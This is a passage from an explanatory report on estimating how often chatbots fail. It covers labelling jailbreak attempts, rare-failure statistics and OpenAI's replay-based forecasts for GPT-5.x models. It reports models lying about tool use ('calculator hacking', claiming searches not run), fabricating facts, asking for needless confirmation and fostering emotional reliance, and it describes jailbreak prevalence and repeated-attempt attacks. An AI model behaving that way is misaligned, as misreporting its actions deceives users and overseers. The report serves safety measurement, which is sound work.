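Ju and colleagues then tried the combined score on 527 user messages from BlenderBot 3 and found that it identified poor messages better than scoring each message alone. However, the team looked for "troll-like" messages by asking crowdworkers whether each message was a good response, which is a problem because a confused or frightened person might also write poor responses. In a larger set of BlenderBot 3 messages, crowdworkers judged 31% of user messages to be poor, but only 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. The others went off topic, ignored the chatbot's last message, made no sense or had some other fault.

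With user-level scores, a user's past behaviour also affects how their new conversations are labelled. Someone who spends an evening trying to break a chatbot may come back months later with a sincere question about their health, and because of their low trust score, any failure in that conversation would be counted as adversarial. An analyst can use the user's record to decide which conversations to read first, but should label each one based on its own text.

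### Asking a model to judge intent

Language models can read a whole conversation and assess what the user was trying to do. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) instructs a classifier to summarise the user's underlying intent before deciding whether the request is safe or harmful. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) gives its model the full conversation history, because a malicious purpose may emerge gradually, and warns it that harmless requests can contain the same patterns as attacks. The model votes several times, and if neither answer leads by at least two votes, it reconsiders the case using the arguments for each. Voting reduces random variation but can't correct a misreading the model makes every time.

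Both sets of instructions tell the grader to judge whether the user means harm, not whether the user is trying to make the chatbot fail. A student who tests a chatbot's limits out of curiosity is adversarial but means no harm. The grader may also label a message "harmful" when someone in despair asks about ways to die, even though that person isn't trying to make the chatbot misbehave. An analyst who adapts such a grader to detect deliberate probing therefore has to rewrite that instruction.

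A chatbot's refusals are a poor way to identify deliberate probing. In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025), treating GPT-4's refusals as a sign of malicious intent worked worst of three approaches, and explicitly asking the model to classify the message worked considerably better. Using refusals to sort conversations for a failure count would also bring back the circularity, since the chatbot's own behaviour would determine which group a conversation belonged to.

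### Defining jailbreaks by toxicity

Some researchers have given up on intent. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled 2.2 million conversations from six collections. They define a jailbreak as any conversation that leads to harmful, toxic or inappropriate content "regardless of user intent", because intent is hard to measure reliably and, in their view, the potential for harm depends on the content. In practice they sorted conversations by toxicity scores:

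| User's side | Chatbot's side | Label | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | Successful jailbreak | 36,288 (1.6%) |
| Toxic | Not toxic | Unsuccessful jailbreak | 73,941 (3.3%) |
| Not toxic | Either | Normal | 2,114,400 (95.0%) |

The table doesn't quite match the definition. If a chatbot abuses a polite user, the conversation contains toxic content but counts as normal. This is the most important kind of failure for anyone measuring ordinary use, but the scheme can never record it, so the failure rate for ordinary users would be zero whatever the chatbot did.

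The scheme also misclassifies conversations in both directions. It labels a conversation as a jailbreak attempt when someone swears at the chatbot over a broken spreadsheet formula, or pastes in an abusive message and asks how to answer it, but it misses someone who uses mild language to coax out dangerous instructions. Creo and colleagues conclude that real jailbreaks are hardly more complex than normal conversations, but that similarity would not be surprising if many of their "jailbreaks" were quarrels or erotica.

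A conversation's source is also not enough to show whether the user was deliberately probing the system. Two of the six collections come from events at DEF CON, a hacker convention. When the team read a sample from these and from ShareGPT, most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Many people were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the system could do.

### How common probing is

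Published estimates range from under 1% to more than a quarter, largely because they count different things.

| People and period | What counted as probing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 users, 2022 | More than 5% of messages flagged | 26% of conversations |
| Vicuna demo users, spring 2023 | Jailbreaking, as judged by people | 1.75% of opening messages |
| WildChat users, 2023–24 | Seven well-known jailbreak prompts | Under 1% of conversations |
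| Six pooled collections, to 2024 | Toxic language from the user | 5.0% of conversations |
| Weekly chatbot users in the UK, 2024 | Ever tried to get a refused answer | 28% of users |

The third row is a minimum because it leaves out every other way of probing. *WildChat* reports 9,845 uses of the seven prompts, which would be 0.95% of conversations if each use were in a different conversation. At least one toxicity tool flagged the replies to about half of these uses. Those flagged replies make up only about 3% of all flagged replies in the collection, but this count leaves out any later replies that a successful jailbreak affected.

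The last row comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), which surveyed 906 people who used a chatbot at least weekly, recruited from a representative sample of UK adults. Of those whose answers it reports, 28% had at some point tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. This figure depends on respondents' memory and honesty, and it counts someone who tried once the same as someone who tries every day. If 28% of users probed in one of every 100 conversations, and all users had the same number of conversations, 0.28% of conversations would be adversarial. The survey is therefore compatible with the low figures in the table.

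None of these figures covers conversations after 2024. Chatbots and their users have changed a good deal since then, so an analyst should measure the adversarial share in the traffic they are studying rather than use a figure from the table.

### Whether provoked failures should count

People who would exclude provoked failures argue that most users will never encounter them. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that jailbreak prompts could make ChatGPT respond in toxic language even to harmless questions, but adds that such prompts are hard to develop and that "normal ChatGPT users are unlikely to be harmed". Microsoft defended Bing similarly. Excluding provoked failures also makes sense for some research questions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, for example, studies whether users notice when a chatbot fails them, and conversations in which the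 user wanted the failure can't help answer that.

But people can easily copy a prompt that was hard to write. Many of the jailbreaks in *WildChat* were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and visitors from 531 IP addresses had used the same one. A failure may also hurt someone other than the user who provoked it. If a chatbot gives someone workable instructions for a weapon, the harm to the eventual victims is much the same even if the user had to try several times.

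A company that reports only its ordinary rate also has an incentive to label too many conversations adversarial, because excluding them can improve that rate. The BlenderBot 3 thresholds show how large the effect can be.

The opposite approach counts every failure in full. This fits Creo and colleagues' view that harm depends on what the chatbot produces, and it requires no judgement about users' motives. But the failure rate then changes with the mix of users, so a new model may look worse than its predecessor even if it is safer with every kind of user.

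Separate reporting avoids both problems, at the price of needing a label. Xu and colleagues report both groups because they want the chatbot to behave well in adversarial conversations and to be engaging in standard ones. Their later experiments show what an ordinary rate alone would hide. They had a small version of BlenderBot 3 reply to messages from real conversations at four levels, from those with no flagged messages to those with at least 5%. Before retraining, 98.2% of its replies were safe at the mildest level and 64.2% at the most hostile. The best retraining methods raised both figures above 99%. Someone who saw only the mildest level would have thought the improvement was less than two points. (The team chose the test cases partly by how good the original replies had been, so these percentages are not rates for the whole deployment.)

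Williams and colleagues likewise recommend using their forecasts from replayed traffic alongside traditional evaluations.

The best-supported option is to publish the ordinary rate, the adversarial rate, the adversarial share and the overall rate, along with the labelling rule, so that readers can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of users. The most important figure depends on the type of failure. For dangerous instructions, which can harm people outside the conversation, it should be the overall count. For insults that only the person who asked for them will read, the ordinary rate is more informative.

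### A label that doesn't punish persistence or distress

The accuracy of separate rates for probing and ordinary use depends on how accurately conversations are labelled, and most of the easily detected signals of probing also appear when a user is having difficulty. Persistence is the clearest example. Among the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question, 68% had tried to get the answer anyway. About half of those who persisted said they wanted specific information. One was writing a book with a gory scene. Another explained that the chatbot had misread the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". A user who tries again to correct a misunderstanding wants the chatbot to succeed.

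The label should therefore require positive evidence that the user wants a reply that breaks the standard. This evidence can be a known jailbreak prompt used to request prohibited content, or a stated plan to test the chatbot's limits. Length, repetition, anger, sexual topics, incoherence and talk of suicide are not evidence of this. Questions about the chatbot's feelings or secret knowledge are not evidence either, because people in a delusional spiral may also ask them.

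Labellers should see only the user's messages and the chatbot's earlier replies, not the reply being judged, so that a shocking answer doesn't make the request look hostile in hindsight. Hiding the reply may reduce accuracy very little. Lin and colleagues' classifier caught 83.5% of jailbreaks from the user's message alone and 82.8% when it was also given the chatbot's reply, a difference well within the noise. Labelling turn by turn also helps when the user stops probing partway through a conversation, as Kevin Roose did.

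Some conversations will remain unclear, and putting them in either group hides the uncertainty. Suppose labellers find 97,000 clearly ordinary conversations with 97 failures, 1,000 clearly adversarial ones with 200, and 2,000 unclear ones with 60. The ordinary failure rate is about 0.10% if all the unclear conversations were adversarial and 0.16% if all of them were ordinary. The overall rate is 0.36% in either case. A company should publish the range for the ordinary rate. If it must choose one figure, it should count the unclear conversations as ordinary to avoid hiding harm to sincere users.

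## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Dividing a sample into ordinary and adversarial conversations leaves fewer failures in each group, and there may be no failures of the most serious kinds in either. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the chatbot's plausible failure rate, but it doesn't show that the chatbot never fails.

### The rule of three

If every turn fails independently with probability *p*, a random sample of *N* turns has a (1 − *p*)ᴺ chance of containing no failures. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

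(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

If a sample of *n* turns contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 100,000 turns without a failure, the upper bound is 0.003%, or three failures per 100,000 turns. The true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero. A failure that occurs in 0.001% of turns has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of this size.

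Multiplying the bound by the daily traffic gives the number of failures that could still be happening each day. At 0.003%, that is 30 failures for a chatbot that handles a million turns a day, and 78,000 for ChatGPT, which handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply will average one a day if it answers a million queries a day. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once a day on average, an analyst would have to grade three days' worth of traffic and find no failures. Showing that it happens less than once a year on average would take three years' worth.

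The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 20% of failures, the bound rises from 3/*N* to 15/*N*, or 0.015% in the example. Automated graders also flag some replies that are not failures, so a count of zero usually means that people have read the flagged replies and found no failures among them.

If the 100,000 turns came from only 1,000 users and failures depend mainly on what a user does, the analyst should apply the rule to the number of users. Up to 0.3% of users could then be prone to the failure. In a stratified sample, the rule applies to each group separately. If a group with 98% of the traffic has 2,000 sampled conversations without a failure, it could still contribute as much as 0.15 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

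### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

The rule of three works for failures the grader already knows to look for. A kind of failure that nobody has described is harder to find, because an auditor can easily overlook one odd reply among hundreds of thousands or dismiss it as a fluke. Williams and colleagues therefore used a more demanding rule. Before looking at production data from GPT-5.4, they publicly recorded (preregistered) the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate.

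To set that rate, they required a new kind of failure to appear at least 10 times in the sample before they would count on finding it. They also allowed for up to 10 new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would be common enough to matter but appear fewer than 10 times. Each kind therefore gets a tenth of the 5%, and the threshold is the rate at which:

probability of fewer than 10 occurrences in *N* samples = 0.05 / 10

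With about 700,000 samples, the answer is 0.00286%, at which the expected number of occurrences is 20. Relaxing each requirement in turn shows how much it adds:

| Occurrences required | New kinds allowed for | Expected occurrences at threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.00043% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.00076% |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.00224% |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 0.00286% |

The first row is the rule of three. The last is almost seven times as high, mostly because of the requirement for 10 occurrences.

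The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new kind of failure. This supports the hypothesis only if the audit catches every kind that occurs at least 10 times, which Williams and colleagues state as an assumption. Their evidence is that, in a retrospective test, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single behaviour that was relatively common. If the audit became reliable only at 50 occurrences, the threshold would rise to 0.01%, and a kind of failure that the audit could never recognise might occur at any rate.

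### Rare prompts and rare replies

A bigger sample lowers these limits only in proportion to its size. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably be missing from a simulation of one million. The chance that such a simulation would include it is about 10%. They suggest that future versions could sample in a way that makes failures more likely and then correct for the bias, and they cite several methods for estimating rare failures.

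The choice of method depends on why the failure is rare. Suppose a chatbot fails in one turn in a million. It might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt. An analyst could then estimate the rate by sampling a very large number of responses to a few prompts. Or it might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Repeating prompts would then be useless unless the sample included one of the failing prompts. Real failures fall between these extremes.

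Angell and colleagues found that much of a failure's rarity can come from how seldom a model replies harmfully to the same request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard test, without any jailbreak. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 18%.

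An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and over so many attempts even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. This judge was probably more accurate than that, because it flagged none of Olmo's answers to 82% of the requests, which implies a false-flag rate of at most about 0.002% if its mistakes were spread evenly. It may have made mistakes more often on Llama's answers.

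### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of prompts to predict the worst prompt in a much larger one. They first measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that one reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. This gives useful information even about prompts that have not yet produced a failure. They then convert each probability *p* into a score:

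score = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that the highest scores should fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample, extend it to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

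Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Users would then be likely to send a prompt that fails about once in 60 attempts, although no prompt in the sample came close to that rate.

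The team tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude trained not to refuse wrote up to 100,000 prompts. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If those figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

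For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per question, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they drew 100 or 500 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but this test was easier because only fairly high probabilities can be measured from a few hundred replies.

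The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. This held by design in these experiments, where one set of instructions generated all the prompts for a question. The assumption is much less safe for production traffic, because users change their prompts in response to the model. A line fitted to the ten riskiest requests in a random sample also can't account for a jailbreak that nobody in the sample used. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled, while forecasting a day of ChatGPT traffic from a sample of 1,000 prompts would require extrapolating by a factor of more than two million.

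### Importance sampling

The other two methods make failures more common and then weight them back to their true frequency. This is called *importance sampling*, and it extends the idea behind weighting a stratified sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, apply it to the inputs:

estimated rate = average of (1 if the output is a failure, otherwise 0) × (input's original probability / input's probability in the altered sample)

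If an input is 1,000 times as common in the altered sample as in the original distribution, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, but its error is large if the altered sample rarely includes the inputs that cause most of the failures.

Wu and Hilton generate the altered sample in two ways. The first method calculates how much each possible word fragment, or *token*, at each position pushes the model towards the unwanted output, and makes the more influential tokens more likely. The second starts with a random input and repeatedly changes one token, favouring changes that move the model closer to producing the unwanted output. This method can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter only together, and it did better on the largest model they tested.

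That model had only four layers, which is still tiny by current standards. The inputs were random strings such as Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code, and a "failure" was one chosen token appearing as the model's next output. Wu and Hilton picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running more than four billion random inputs. Each method had only about 65,000 runs, so simple random sampling would almost always have found nothing. On the four-layer model, the one-token-at-a-time method was typically off by a factor of about five, compared with 14 for guessing the same probability every time. Both figures include an adjustment fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities were known, and an analyst studying a real failure would not have those probabilities.

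The team also tried a method that doesn't require finding a failing input. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines 65,000 samples of each into more than four billion artificial samples. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about nine. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer method that also uses internal activations, but the paper keeps the same single-token task and range of probabilities.

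Importance sampling is hard to use on chatbot prompts mainly because the formula requires each prompt's original probability, and nobody can calculate the probability that a ChatGPT user will type a particular message. Wu and Hilton could calculate it for their inputs because they had defined the distribution themselves, with every token independent of the rest. They suggest using another model to generate inputs whose probabilities can be calculated, but the estimate would then apply to that model's imitation of users.

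Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and altering the model. They average the difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that average to the activations as the model writes, which makes harmful replies more likely. They bring the altered copy closer to the original by blending the two or switching back to the original after the first few tokens. After choosing the settings that give the most stable estimates, they draw replies from the altered copy and have a judge mark the harmful ones. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it.

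On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 altered replies mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. For two everyday failures, flattery and made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading but innocent questions, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The comparison excluded prompts that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary replies, so it did not directly check estimates far below one in 10,000.

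Some of the estimates are far lower than that, and they can change greatly with the wording of the prompt. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one request about belittling people was five in a trillion. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, none written as an attack, it was 0.15%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to other people who want the same thing.

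To predict the risk from unseen prompts, Angell and colleagues estimated the probabilities for 30% of 7,725 rewordings and used them to forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Each original request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so almost every prompt in the second group had other rewordings of the same request in the first. Like Jones and colleagues, they assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

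A company could apply this method to a random sample of real prompts and average the results to estimate the failure rate per turn. The average would include failures that are rare because the model seldom gives the bad reply, but it would miss failures that only occur on prompts outside the sample. The method also requires access to the model's weights. So far, Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single-turn prompts and on models that don't reason before answering, so their results don't show whether it works for long conversations.

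### What adversarial tests add

Adversarial testers look for the prompts that a random sample would miss. If they record their attempts, the records show how much effort it takes to produce a failure but, like a posted transcript, not how often the failure happens in actual use.

*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. It reports tests of a prototype car assistant with six different language models, in which another model played the driver. In 5,655 unguided conversations, the simulated driver only pursued a goal, such as finding a route without tolls. In 2,895 guided conversations, it also used strategies designed to cause failures, such as changing the subject and returning to it, adding conditions one at a time, or asking for something dangerous. Once a strategy had caused its intended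 failure, the software dropped it and tried others. The same six models failed in 19.2% of the unguided conversations and 82.7% of the guided ones.

The guided conversations were better for finding problems. They included 2,394 distinct failed conversations, compared with 1,084 among almost twice as many unguided ones. But the strategies may not explain the whole gap, because the guided drivers could also be polite or impatient instead of neutral, and some had ten turns instead of eight.

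Neither percentage measures how often failures occur in real use, because the drivers were simulated and a conversation counted as a failure if an automated judge scored its quality below 0.75 out of 1. The judge found a missed condition in 44.4% of the unguided conversations, which means many of these conversations passed despite an error that would annoy a real driver.

Even if the simulated drivers were realistic, calculating the prevalence of failures would require knowing how often real drivers behave like the guided ones. If 2% of conversations resembled the guided group and the rest the unguided group, the assistant would fail in 20.5% of all conversations. If 20% did, it would fail in 31.9%. The same problem affects tests built from prompts that made earlier models fail, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts.

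Some of the guided behaviour may be fairly common. One strategy was to ask for trips with at least three stops and tight deadlines, and the judge found poor planning in 62.3% of guided conversations but only 0.6% of unguided ones. A parent collecting two children and a prescription before the shops close might make the same request without wanting the assistant to fail. The manufacturer's next step would be to count such requests in real logs, because the resulting failures belong in the ordinary failure rate.

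Wu and Hilton explain that any method of searching for bad prompts can become a form of importance sampling, provided the analyst can calculate how likely each prompt was under both the search and the original distribution. Adversarial tests lack these probabilities, so the analyst can't weight the failures to match their frequency in real use.

### When prevalence is the wrong measure

For some failures, a single occurrence would be unacceptable. Wu and Hilton give this as one reason to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling, since a model may handle far more inputs after release than during training. If one case could kill many people, knowing that the failure occurs in less than 0.003% of turns is little reassurance. Prevalence still matters for severe failures, though. When a chatbot encourages self-harm in sincere conversations, the company needs to know how many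 people are affected as well as how bad each case is.

Prevalence is also misleading when someone is determined to cause the failure. A random sample shows what users happened to type, but an attacker can choose a prompt and repeat it. If a prompt works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who runs it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the rule of three in reverse. A script could easily make that many attempts unless the company notices and blocks the account. Once a working prompt starts to circulate, the failure can become common even if it was rare last month.

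For these cases, the useful measures are how many attempts and how much time a success takes, and what skill and access the attacker needs. Jones and colleagues warn that optimised attacks may find failures too rare to come up in practice, or miss real ones because they search the wrong kinds of prompt. If testers find no failures, they can't apply the rule of three, because they didn't draw their attempts at random from what an attacker might try. They should publish their methods and the number of attempts with each, so that others can see which approaches remain untested.

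## Forecasting a new model's failure rates by replaying real conversations

Before a company releases a new model, it has no logs of the public using it, but it does have logs from the model being replaced. In *deployment simulation*, developers take real conversations with the old model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. They use the share of new replies that break the written standard to forecast the new model's failure rate.

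OpenAI published its main test of the method, a study by Williams and colleagues, in June 2026. The study grew out of a December 2025 post on the company's alignment research blog, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, and uses a slightly refined version of that post's list of misaligned behaviours.

### The procedure

1. The developers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message they keep the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and remove everything later.
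2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody has described before.
4. The developers add any new kinds to their list of failures and freeze the grading instructions for each item on the list.
5. The graders count the failures in the simulated replies. These rates are the forecast, and the company can use them when deciding whether to release the model.
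6. After release, the same graders count failures in real conversations with the new model, and the developers report how far off the forecast was.

Suppose a user asked the old model for train times, then said one of them looked wrong and asked the model to check it. The new model receives both of the user's messages and the old model's first answer, and writes the next reply. If it claims to have looked up the time without doing so, the grader counts one case of lying about tools.

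Because the prefixes are a random sample, ordinary and adversarial conversations appear in their usual proportions, and the forecast estimates the overall failure rate. An analyst could also forecast the ordinary and adversarial failure rates separately by labelling the prefixes by the user's intent before replaying them. Replaying the same prefixes with both models keeps the mix of users constant.

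The final step compares the forecast with the failure rate the grader measures in real traffic, which may differ from the true rate. If the grader misses half the failures both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly and still be half the true rate.

### The forecasts and their rivals

Williams and colleagues used the roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations described earlier, which came from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

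The team compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. The simpler one is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts on which earlier models had failed. OpenAI reports results on this set in its *system cards*, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says that it made the set difficult on purpose because models had scored almost perfectly on an older one, and that the error rates don't represent average production traffic.

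Challenging Prompts can come from users probing the model or from sincere requests that went badly, so they aren't a sample of adversarial conversations either. Because the selection also depends on the weaknesses of past models, a new model can do well on the set while failing in ways its predecessors didn't.

### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

The results for violent wrongdoing, which means helping with violent crime, show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

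| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on Challenging Prompts | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Failures in simulation, per 100,000 turns | 26.2 | 15.9 |
| Failures in production, per 100,000 turns | 24.9 | 15.9 |

Results on Challenging Prompts suggested that GPT-5.4 would fail more often than GPT-5.2, but the production failure rate fell by more than a third, as the simulation had predicted. Both results can be accurate. Suppose that prompts as hard as those in the test set make up 100 of every 100,000 turns. They would produce about two failures with GPT-5.2 and three with GPT-5.4. The remaining failures, 23 with GPT-5.2 and 13 with GPT-5.4, would come from the other turns, where GPT-5.4 did much better.

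The rise on Challenging Prompts may also be noise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a 2.5% failure rate for GPT-5.2 in this category, which leaves hardly any rise. The same card reports 2.1% for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 6.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns in both cards that it tests the latest versions of older models, so their scores can change from card to card.

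Across the three model changes, both methods covered 13 cases in which a failure's production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. This is the most favourable result in the study, and it needs some qualification.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt in the set, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine out of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven out of ten. Much of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from that one category, though the inability to detect a change there is still a weakness of Challenging Prompts.

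The 13 cases also include only changes that turned out to be large, which nobody can identify before release. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 12 out of 13 as 92% right after mentioning the study's 20 categories, but that figure covers only the nine that have Challenging Prompts. For large changes across all the categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The article also omits the comparison of the rates themselves, which was unfavourable to the simulation.

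### Predicting the rates

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. These are some of its best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 turns:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
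| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools came within 5% of the new rate, even though that rate had more than tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a search. The simulation suggested that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

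Before seeing the results, the team chose a scoring rule called negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* failures among *N* graded replies, it is:

score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The simulation scored lower (better) in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.66, which does not support the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate.

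This rule gives more weight to common failures. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and this worsened the simulation's average, relative to the old rates, more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. A company that cares about rare but severe failures might prefer a rule that gives each category equal weight. The two methods were also close by that standard, with a median error for GPT-5.4 of a factor of about 1.5 for both.

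Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to how little changed between the two models. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This pattern is partly to be expected, because the old rate is by definition a poor forecast wherever the rate changed a lot.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. Any sensible forecast would produce a high correlation, because some failures are about 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's old rates.

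The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts, with the lower score in six of nine categories. To turn scores on those prompts into production rates, the team fitted a line for each category to results from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with both rates on a logarithmic scale. But three points are a fragile basis for a forecast, and almost all the simulation's net advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In the last two, GPT-5.4 had no failures on Challenging Prompts.

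### The forecasts changed after release

Williams and colleagues preregistered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day. After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing the simulation with. A programming error had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and a mistyped rate for fabricated facts under GPT-5.2 had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

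| Version of the analysis | Simulation better than old rates | *p* | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The final *p*-value for Challenging Prompts is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say the result isn't confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that they adjusted it to get the answer they wanted.

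The April revision matters more for anyone who wants to use the method. The outcomes were still hidden, so the team couldn't fit its revised forecasts to them, but it filed those forecasts more than six weeks after the first ones, too late to inform the release. Only the March forecasts could have done so, and they weren't significantly better than either alternative. In its summary for general readers, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered and doesn't mention the revision.

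### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product, or because users send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the prompts are then the same as in production, so apart from sampling noise any difference in the failure rate comes from the simulation. The two sources of error multiply:

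forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate when replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate when replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations / actual rate)

If the simulation halves a failure rate and the older prompts double it, the errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect. This is a good reason to report each error as well as the total error.

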